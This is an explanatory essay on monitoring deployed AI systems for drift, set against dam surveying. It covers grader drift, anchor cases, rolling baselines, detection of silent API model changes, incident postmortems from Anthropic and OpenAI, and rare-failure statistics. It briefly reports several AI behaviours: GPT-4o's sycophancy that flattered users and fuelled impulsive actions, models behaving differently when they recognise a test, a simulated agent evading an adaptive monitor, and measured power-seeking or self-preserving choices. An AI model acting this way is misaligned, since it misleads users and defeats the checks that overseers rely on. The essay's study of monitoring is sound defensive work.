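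The company chooses each new version before labeling a fresh set of questions to test it. It uses these labels to calculate an allowance, an upper bound on the new version's failure rate, before putting that version into service. A gambler bets that failures will exceed the current allowance and carries the stake over from each version to the next, so evidence from before an upgrade still counts. Each allowance has a small chance of being too low, so the company divides a fixed error budget among all the sets it labels, including those for versions it never uses.

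Dubey and Huo set a total false alarm budget of 5% and replayed stored results from a language model. All 210 sequences with a harmful shift triggered an alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 harmless or unchanged sequences did. But the method needs the correct answer to every question the gambler bets on, and fresh labels for every new version.

In another experiment, Dubey and Huo replaced the model with a weaker one. The failure rate stayed at 9.9% with fresh labels, just under the 10% target, but rose to 16.4% with settings based on the old model. Fresh labels are especially important here because the alarm might not have gone off at 16.4%, which is below the 17.5% allowance calculated from 100 labelled questions. With 1,000 labelled questions, the same formula gives an allowance of about 12%.

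## When the baseline moves

A monitoring test compares new measurements with a baseline, so an error in the baseline looks just like a change in the thing being monitored. If the ground under a surveyor's reference point sinks by 3 millimetres, a dam that has not moved seems to have risen by the same amount. Surveyors guard against this by testing their reference points and working out how much movement to expect from the season and the water level. Companies that monitor AI systems need substitutes for these methods.

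### Testing the reference points

In the monitoring process that Teunissen and colleagues describe, the surveyor tests both the reference points and the points on the dam for stability between epochs. If the reference points pass a global congruence test, the surveyor can use all of them as the baseline. Otherwise, the surveyor has to find the ones that moved.

One common method is the iterative weighted similarity transformation. The surveyor uses the coordinate differences between two epochs to find the shift and rotation that best align the two sets of points. The surveyor then gives each point a weight inversely proportional to its remaining displacement, aligns the points again, and repeats until the weights settle. A point that has moved far ends up with little influence on the baseline, whereas ordinary least squares would spread its movement over all the other points.

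With heights, the only unknown is a common shift, which the method estimates with the median change. Suppose one of five reference points sinks by 10 millimetres. Because of smearing, it first appears to sink by 8 and the other four appear to rise by 2. The median change is a rise of 2 millimetres. Subtracting it leaves four points with no displacement and one that has sunk by 10, which the surveyor can test for significance and drop from the baseline.

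Nowel and Kamiński stress that such methods are robust to the movement of single points but not to blunders, so the surveyor must first remove blunders from the readings. The methods also need most of the points to be stable, as does the search for displaced points on the crest. Odziemczyk (2025), in *Hybrid algorithm for identification of stable reference points in a monitoring network*, searches for the alignment that identifies a whole group of points as stable, but a group that moves together can still look stable.

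*Effects of Displaced Reference Points on Deformation Analysis* distinguishes stretching of the reference block from a shift or rotation of the whole block. A crew can detect stretching by measuring the distances between the reference points, but a shift or rotation leaves those distances unchanged. If a crew takes its direction from two reference points 100 metres apart and one of them moves sideways by 2 millimetres, the distance between them hardly changes, but a point on the dam 500 metres away appears to have moved by 10 millimetres. The best defence is to spread the reference points over ground that is unlikely to move as one piece.

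### Subtracting the water and the season

Even with perfect reference points, a concrete dam moves all year. Engineers therefore predict its normal movement with a regression on water level, season and time:

d = a₀ + a₁h + a₂h² + a₃h³ + b₁ cos s + b₂ sin s + c₁t + c₂ ln(1 + t)

Here d is the expected position of a point and h is the water level. The season s is an angle that goes from 0 to 360 degrees over the year, and t is the time since monitoring began. The powers of h describe how the dam bends under the weight of the water, the sine and cosine describe the effect of temperature, and the last two terms describe lasting changes such as creep. Engineers estimate the coefficients from several years of readings, and some add more terms.

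Suppose the fitted formula for the position of a dam's crest is 12h³ + 5 cos s + 0.2t, in millimetres downstream. The water level h is 1 when the reservoir is full, s is zero in midwinter and t is in years. After ten years, with a full reservoir in midwinter, the expected position is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 millimetres. Six months later, with the reservoir half full, it is 1.5 − 5 + 2.1 = −1.4 millimetres. The crest should therefore move about 20 millimetres between the two surveys even if nothing is wrong.

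The surveyor subtracts the predicted position from the measured one and tests whether the difference is significant. If the difference normally has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and the crest is at 22.5 millimetres the following winter instead of the predicted 19.2, the difference of 3.3 millimetres is significant.

Such a model can fail in two ways. Many reservoirs fill and empty at the same time every year, so the regression cannot separate the effects of water level and temperature. Its predictions will be good in ordinary years and poor in a year when the reservoir stays low. The model can also absorb the movement engineers are looking for. If a dam leans a little further every year, the time terms will fit the lean, and the remainder will look harmless. Engineers therefore have to check the time terms as well as the remainder.

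An AI system's performance may rise and fall in regular cycles. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The scores averaged 0.63 and showed no long-term trend, but they varied in daily and weekly patterns, with a difference of 0.14 between the highest and lowest points. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use cheaper methods when servers are busy, but they did not test this.

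The strength of these rhythms is uncertain. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute about 20% of the variation over time to them. But averages of ten such answers would vary by about 0.08 by chance alone, and rhythms with the reported amplitudes, about 0.015 each, would explain only about 10% of the variation. The study also covers just one model and one problem. Still, a company can easily avoid the risk by comparing Monday mornings with earlier Monday mornings.

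### Three sources of drift

Naveed and colleagues distinguish between data drift, a shift in the inputs, and concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Concept drift is what caused the chatbot to keep quoting an old refund period. A third kind, label drift, is a shift in the outputs.

To decide what to do about an alarm, a company also needs to know where the change came from. Suppose the share of flagged answers rises from 1.0% to 1.3%. The cause may be any of the following:

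- **The users.** More people are asking medical questions, which the chatbot has always answered less well.
- **The model or its serving software.** The provider has compressed the model to save money, or a faulty server is corrupting some answers.
- **The grader.** Its maker has released a stricter version.

In the first case the company might improve the chatbot's medical answers, in the second it should undo the change, and in the third the chatbot needs no repair.

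Changing the grader can shift scores substantially. Li (*Who Drifted*, 2026) had two versions of Google's Gemini grade the same 1,498 chatbot answers. The newer version's average scores were up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. When Li kept the older version but told it to grade more strictly, its average scores fell by up to 0.15, and by up to 0.23 on a set of summaries.

A grader can also become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps (2026)* describes how a grader's agreement with human judgement can fall because users' behaviour, the company's policies or the mix of cases changes. For example, a grader told to check for a 60-day refund period will mark correct answers as wrong once the company shortens the period to 30 days.

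### Substitutes for a reference point

A company can hold one part of this system fixed and monitor the others against it, but none of the available reference points is as good as a survey pillar on bedrock.

| Substitute | What stays fixed | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe set | The questions | A change in the model, its software or the grader | Users may start asking about other things |
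| Frozen grader | The grader | A change in the users or the model | It may misjudge new kinds of answers |
| Human-labelled anchor cases | The answers and their correct labels | A change in the grader | They show nothing about errors on new kinds of answers |
| Old model on part of the traffic | One version of the model | A difference between the old and new versions | Precise comparisons take a long time |
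| Comparison within types of use | The type of question | A change within one type | It hides harm caused by a change in the mix |

With a probe set, a change in the answers cannot come from users asking different questions. *RADE (2026)* recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh one. It measures the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. Suppose an update makes a chatbot refuse 15 of 1,000 probe questions that it used to answer, and answer 15 that it used to refuse. The refusal rate stays the same, but the type of outcome has changed for 3% of the questions, and someone can inspect those 30.

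The company should first run the old version twice, because answers vary by chance. If those two runs differ on 2% of the questions, a 3% difference is not much more than noise. The measure also misses changes in content, such as a correct refund period becoming wrong. And a model, unlike a dam, may behave differently when it recognises a test.

**Frozen graders.** A company can freeze a grader that it runs on its own computers, but a provider may change or withdraw a rented one. A frozen grader can still lose accuracy, as in the refund example, so people need to check it on recent answers. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations (2026)* describes one such routine. Every week, people label about 300 explanations of recommendations, with extra weight on new items, where drift is most likely. The grader passes if its results fall within the range of the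 human raters' results.

In a large online trial, the grader stayed within that range every week. But the range widens when people disagree more, so the test is least strict on the hardest cases. The test is also fairly imprecise, since a sample of 300 has a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points if the grader agrees with people 90% of the time.

**Human-labelled anchor cases.** Anchor cases are old answers that people have labelled once. If the grader's scores on them change, the grader must have changed, because the answers and labels have not. Li uses anchor cases to work out whether a change in the chatbot or in the grader caused an alarm. After every five new answers, the grader scores one of 200 anchor cases again. One anytime-valid test monitors the gap between these scores and the human labels, and another monitors the scores of new answers. If the anchor test raises an alarm first,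 or within 300 answers after the other test does, the method attributes the alarm to the grader.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. When the grader switched to the newer Gemini version, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs, after about 500 answers. With only 50 anchor cases and one check every 20 answers, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs. A test on a rolling window of recent gaps, which Li calls the industry standard, gave a false alarm in 75% of streams with no change, because it repeated a test at the 5% level without correction.

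With too few anchor cases, the method can also misidentify what changed. In another experiment, Li made the grader abruptly harsher. With the small anchor set, the method wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs, because the test on new answers raised an alarm long before the anchor test did. This never happened with the large set. If the chatbot and the grader change together, the method is designed to report only the grader's change, so a real decline in the chatbot can stay hidden until the company has dealt with the grader.

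*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift (2026)* recommends using anchor cases before a new grader scores anything important. If the new grader is merely stricter by a constant amount, the company can correct its scores. If it ranks answers differently, the company has to grade the old answers again. If its scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones, the company should not use it.

However, anchor cases can only show that the grader has changed. The company needs fresh human labels to detect the problem that *PromptOps* describes, in which an unchanged grader starts to misjudge new kinds of answers.

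An old model version kept running on a random part of the traffic is the closest equivalent to the surveyor's reference point. Both versions serve the same kinds of users on the same days, and the same grader checks them. If the grader flagged 1.0% of answers before an upgrade, and afterwards flags 1.5% of the new version's answers and 1.4% of the old version's, most of the rise did not come from the upgrade.

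The comparison is imprecise if the old version produces only 5% of 10,000 daily answers, because its flagged share then has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points after one day and 0.1 after a month. Even after a month, the remaining difference of 0.1 points would not be significant. The comparison also fails if a fault in shared serving software affects both versions equally, or if the grader misjudges one version's style more than the other's.

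**Comparison within types of use.** If a company compares billing questions with billing questions and medical ones with medical ones, a change in the mix no longer causes an alarm. Separate tests can also reveal a problem in one topic. In Li's experiments, they detected a mild decline confined to one topic, which a single test on the scores of all topics combined never detected at any of three sampling rates. But the company must run a test for each type, with fewer answers in each. Like WATCH, this approach doesn't count the extra harm when users shift towards questions that the chatbot answers badly, so the company should still track the overall failure rate.

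### A baseline that follows the drift

Many monitoring systems avoid an outdated baseline by comparing each day with the week before. This rolling baseline adapts automatically to new users and new model versions, but it also adapts to a slow decline, so the comparison can miss it.

Suppose a measure of bad answers rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day, or 10 standard deviations in 100 days. The previous seven days are four days back on average, so apart from random variation, the measure is never more than 0.4 standard deviations above their mean. If the company set an alarm at three standard deviations of this difference, it would get an alarm on about one day in 210, compared with one in 370 if nothing were changing. It would probably dismiss such a rare alarm as false.

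With a fixed baseline and an alarm at three standard deviations, there is a 50% chance of an alarm by day 19. But a fixed baseline also keeps producing alarms after a harmless change. If the company tells its chatbot to write shorter answers, their average length will differ from the original baseline every day from then on.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports the same trade-off in simulated groups of AI agents. Charts with a fixed baseline raised alarms when agents learned legitimately from their surroundings. Charts with an adaptive baseline missed an agent that turned against the others slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off but have not proved it.

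The problem may be less severe if people can judge the changes. A company can keep a fixed baseline and replace it only after someone has reviewed and accepted a change. It should also keep the original baseline, because small accepted increases in the failure rate can add up, as small movements of a dam between readings can.

A fixed baseline is also wrong if the decline began before anyone recorded the baseline. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, models began to lose accuracy from the first turn of a conversation, so the baseline period already contained the decline. The paper also shows that an alarm threshold may not transfer between models. A cumulative sum chart with thresholds set on one model detected only 6 of 18 deliberate changes in a second model and 1 of 18 in a third. Another rule detected more of the changes, but gave false alarms in a quarter to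 a half of the conversations where nothing had changed.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three separate bugs and explains why the company took weeks to find them.

The first began on August 5, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how the system distributed requests made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once a user's request went to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, so some users got many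 bad answers while others got none.

The second bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally assigned a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The third bug also dates from late August, after engineers rewrote the code that selects each word and removed an older workaround they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that sometimes made the software discard the most probable word. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

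Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, which looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine change. Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

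A calculation shows why the first bug was hard to detect at the start. Suppose ordinary requests fail 5% of the time and misrouted ones 50%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5.0% to 5.4%, which would not be significant in a sample of 10,000. With 16% misrouted, it rises to 12.2%, and a few hundred graded answers would be enough to detect the change. But the sample has to come from the servers that users reach. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Comparing failure rates between types of server would probably have revealed the problem earlier.

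### A second episode in 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made Claude Code worse between March 4 and April 20, 2026:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning so that users would wait less.
- On March 26, it changed the software to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it at every later step too, so Claude seemed forgetful.
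- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the quality of the code.

The complaints were again hard to tell from normal variation at first, and neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the second problem from staff. The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of testing, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set during the investigation.

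The first change, which reduced reasoning, was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results, but the company accepted the loss in return for faster answers. In surveying terms, it had detected the movement but set the alarm limit higher than its users would accept. It reversed the decision on April 7, after users complained.

Anthropic plans to have more staff use the exact version the public gets, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's instructions, and introduce risky changes gradually. User complaints were also valuable in both episodes because they arrived before the company's evaluations found anything.

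### Detecting a silent change from outside

Companies that rent a model have even less information than Anthropic had, because the provider may change the model without telling them. Researchers have developed cheap ways to check for such changes. *You've Changed* (2025) presents a method that sends the same prompts to a model at different times and compares linguistic features of the answers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

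*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for detecting changes to a model. It sends only the letter "x" and requests a single token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the token itself. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares their averages from two periods. It can detect the change from a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

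They monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

Their alarm rule resembles the surveyor's two-stage rule. They flagged a change only if the test statistic exceeded a fixed value and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. But the fixed value is unrelated to harm. And because they used a rolling baseline, comparing each day with the day before, a provider that altered a model in many small steps could escape detection.

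In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned token probabilities. They therefore propose a method for detecting model changes that needs only the output text. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model picks the most likely token, and search for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied. On these prompts, tiny variations in the computation decide which token appears. Even a small change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then appears nearly every time.

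The method sends five such prompts three times each. An unchanged model with an exact tie gives three identical answers to a single prompt 25% of the time, so one prompt is not enough. If the prompts are independent, this happens on all five in only about one in 1,000 checks. In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had begun to answer requests for one Mistral model with a different, larger one.

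These methods show that something has changed, not that it has become worse, and many changes are legitimate. *CertClaim (2026)* points out that several audits compare a service with one reference configuration, so an honest provider that changes its settings can look like one that has secretly swapped the model. *API-TAIL (2026)* is designed to detect providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. To limit false alarms, it requires a false alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation.

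Detection also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tested whether an auditor could detect a compressed version of a small model. The auditor flagged 42% of the compressed model's answers with one kind of prompt but only 6% with another, barely more than the false alarm rate of about 5%.

Any of these methods could have missed Anthropic's problems. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, an outside monitor sending one request an hour would have had about a 17% chance per day of reaching a wrong server at least once. Because the system tended to send each user back to the same type of server, the monitor might have missed the fault for weeks. The changes in 2026 affected Claude Code but not the interface through which other companies use Claude, so a monitor connected to that interface would have correctly found no change.

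## Setting limits when the failure rate is unknown

A company that doesn't know how often its AI system fails will find it hard to decide how much failure should set off an alarm. Dam engineers have a similar problem, because dams fail too rarely for anyone to observe a failure rate at a single site. If a dam has stood for 100 years, that record alone shows with 95% confidence only that its chance of failing is below about 3% a year, and people living downstream would want a much lower figure.

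Engineers have a physical model that connects movement with failure, so they don't rely on the record. They know roughly how far an earth dam can settle before it cracks, and how water in a crack carries soil away, so they can set a limit on movement for a dam that has never come close to failing.

Part of this chain also exists for AI outputs. If a chatbot tells someone to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, a doctor can estimate the harm. But ordinary measurements don't show how close a chatbot is to giving such an answer. A grader passes a correct answer even if the chatbot nearly gave a fatal one.

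Some developers hope to fill this gap with safety cases, although for now a company has to begin by counting failures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

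### What a clean record proves

If the true failure rate is r and outputs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If people check 10,000 answers and find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. The same rule gives the dam's figure of 3% a year.

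Detecting a change takes more data. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2 in 10,000 with a one-sided 5% test. With r₀ as the old rate and r₁ as the new one, it needs about

n = (1.645√r₀ + 0.84√r₁)² / (r₁ − r₀)² = 80,000

correctly labelled answers. At the old rate they would contain 8 failures on average, and at the new rate 16. An alarm at 13 failures would detect the doubling 81% of the time and give a false alarm 6% of the time.

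| Normal failure rate | Clean answers needed to show that the rate is no higher | Answers needed to detect a doubling | Time to detect a doubling at 1,000 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 800 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 8 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 80 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 million | 22 years |

These sample sizes assume that the company knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a baseline sample of the same size, it needs about 185,000 answers in each period. It needs even more if failures tend to occur together.

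Large changes are much easier to detect. About 3,000 answers are enough to detect a rise from 1 to 10 failures in 10,000, with an alarm set at the second failure. A company that can label only 3,000 answers a month can monitor for a tenfold rise, but it shouldn't claim to be monitoring for a doubling.

### When the grader gets slightly worse

All these numbers assume correct labels, which an AI grader doesn't provide. Suppose the earlier grader, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, is checking a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 answers. If the grader's specificity falls to 98.5% and nobody notices, the share of flagged answers rises from 1.01% to 1.51%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, still using the old specificity, then gives 57 failures in 10,000, or 57 times the true rate. Grading more answers won't reduce this error, because it comes from the grader and not from chance.

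To keep this error no larger than the failure rate, the company would have to know the specificity to within 0.009 percentage points. That would take human labels for almost five million acceptable answers, and with that many labels the company could count the failures directly.

It takes less work to have the grader flag possible failures and have people confirm which are real. To detect the doubling, the grader would have to check about 89,000 answers rather than 80,000, because it misses a tenth of the failures. It would flag about 900 for people to read. If the specificity then fell to 98.5%, people would have about 1,340 answers to read, but the count of confirmed failures would stay the same.

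This method still depends on the grader's sensitivity. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 45% as the failure rate doubled, the number of confirmed failures wouldn't change. To detect such a drop, the company needs known failures among its anchor cases. Real failures are scarce, and the grader may catch invented ones more easily.

OpenAI monitors models in training with a similar division of labour, though machines do most of the checking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

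### Counting rare conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often people show signs of a mental health crisis or emotional dependence when they talk to ChatGPT. It also estimates how much an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that didn't fully comply with the company's guidelines. The last column of the table is calculated from the old and new versions' scores on a deliberately difficult test.

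| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in bad responses, real traffic | Fall in bad responses, difficult test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 94% |

These percentages are small, but 0.15% of a million users is 1,500 people. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers substantially. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For messages about psychosis or mania, a detector with 99.99% specificity would still flag about as many ordinary messages as real ones. OpenAI also expects its definitions to change, so later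 estimates may not be comparable with these, and a rise next year could come from the users, the chatbot or the definition.

The announcement gives the reductions but not the failure rates before and after the update, so a reader can't compare those rates with any limit. The difficult test doesn't provide them either, because OpenAI selected cases that were likely to produce bad responses. The last two columns show that the test isn't a reliable guide even to the size of an improvement.

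Still, OpenAI's limits for each type of conversation are easier to check than a single limit for the whole service. Suppose 100 in every million messages are about psychosis or mania, and 5% of the replies to them are bad. That is only five bad replies per million messages, far too few to monitor in a random sample. But if OpenAI first finds 1,000 messages about psychosis or mania, it can expect about 50 bad replies, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

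The estimate covers only the conversations the detector finds. In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. The chatbot may well handle those conversations worst.

Human labels are uncertain too. When clinicians judged whether responses were desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. If two clinicians are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 74% agreement means each is right about 85% of the time. Clinicians would presumably agree more often on ordinary conversations, but for the hardest ones the company has to decide what counts as a failure before it can set a limit.

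### Past behaviour and tolerable harm

The easiest limit to set is one based on past behaviour. For example, a company can decide to act when the failure rate exceeds the highest rate it saw in the first six months. Such a limit helps the company notice that something has changed, but setting it this way assumes that the failure rate in those months was acceptable. A chatbot that was dangerous at launch can stay equally dangerous without setting off an alarm.

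Working back from tolerable harm is closer to what dam engineers do. Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 10,000 daily answers concern doses of medicine, and the company will accept at most one injury from a wrong dose in ten years. The chatbot gives about 1.8 million such answers in that time. If one wrong dose in 50 leads to an injury, the company can tolerate 50 wrong doses, so the limit is about one wrong dose per 36,500 answers about doses.

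By the rule of three, showing that the chatbot meets this limit takes about 110,000 dose answers without a failure, or seven months of traffic. The least certain number in the calculation is the share of wrong doses that cause an injury, assumed to be one in 50, which depends on how many people follow the advice and how many ask a pharmacist first. If the share is one in five, the limit becomes 1 in 365,000 and showing that the chatbot meets it takes six years.

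The calculation also depends on how many people use the chatbot. If traffic grows a hundredfold and the failure rate stays at the limit, the service will injure ten people a year. A company that wants to cap the number of injuries must therefore lower the limit as traffic grows.

### Forecasting failures from tests

A company has to set its first limits before it has any record of real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate from a small test how a model will behave when it receives far more questions.

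As well as recording whether a model failed on a question, evaluators can estimate the probability that it would fail if asked the same question again, called the elicitation probability. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to a question once in 1,000 attempts, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, even though the model will probably pass a test that asks the question only once.

Most of the risk often comes from a few questions with high elicitation probabilities, so the method extrapolates from the worst questions in the test. If the worst of n questions has an elicitation probability of 10⁻ᵏ, Jones and colleagues assume that k shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 questions produces a failure once in a million attempts, k is 6, and if the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000, k is 4. Each tenfold increase in n then reduces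 k by a third. For the worst of 10,000 questions, k should be about 2.7, or one failure in 460 attempts, and for the worst of 100,000, about 1.8, or one in 60. In practice, they fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

The researchers tested the method on questions they generated to make Claude models explain how to produce 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the questions did so 72% of the time. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions,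 again with smaller errors than the simpler method.

A service can also be risky when each question is very unlikely to cause a failure. If users ask 100,000 questions and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The method can also forecast this combined risk, but its forecasts are off by more than a factor of ten on average.

Forecasts this rough can't provide an exact alarm limit. If a company forecasts one failure in 10,000 and the true rate is one in 1,000, an alarm set to detect a doubling of the forecast rate will sound almost immediately. Forecasts also depend on future users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers, but people who want dangerous information will change their approach when their first attempt fails. Still, a forecast could show that a model isn't ready for release, or how large a safety margin it needs.

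Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real time during deployment. This is probably the closest counterpart to a dam's displacement, because it can rise before any user receives a bad answer. But the company has to know which bad behaviour to look for.

### When the numbers look good and the testers object

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update anyway.

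The standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' concerns, and released the model.

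A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. People often like a chatbot that agrees with them, so more data could have made the misleading result more significant. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The site engineer at Nicoll Highway made a similar mistake on the morning of the collapse, when he took low strut forces as reassuring even though the fault itself had made them low.

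OpenAI now calls the release the wrong decision and has committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. This commitment seems right, because delaying a launch usually does little harm. If releasing a bad update does four times as much harm as delaying a good one, then under the rule for choosing by consequences, the company should delay once the chance of a bad update reaches 20%. A shared feeling among several experienced testers that something is wrong could easily justify that estimate. If they object to every update, however, the company will learn to ignore them, so it should record how often they turn out to be right.

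### A failure rate measured over 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, can measure its failures far better than a chatbot company can. Crashes are hard to miss, the cars record how far they have driven, and human drivers provide a benchmark.

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. A count of 185 has a 95% margin of error of about 15%, so chance can't explain the difference.

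An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) shows that the reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco. The study covers about 64 Waymo crashes in total, so chance may explain some of this variation, but an alarm limit on the national rate could still miss a problem in one city.

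Even 271 million miles are too few to assess the rarest events. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower.

In November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state called this an "imminent hazard". Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car crashed, so the incidents didn't affect its crash rate.

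Waiting for the crash rate to rise would have been a poor plan. Suppose 5% of Waymo's miles are on freeways and the injury crash rate there doubles. Over 271 million miles, that would add about nine crashes to the expected 185, which is less than the normal random variation of about 14. The regulator had seen cars fail where workers stand on the road, so it could foresee injuries without waiting to count them. In effect, it had a physical model of the danger, and such models are easier to find for cars than for chatbots.

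### What the law requires

Laws on AI monitoring mostly require companies to watch their systems and report certain events, and rarely specify an acceptable failure rate. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The act also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

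California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under that law. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, and can also apply to models it uses only internally when the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

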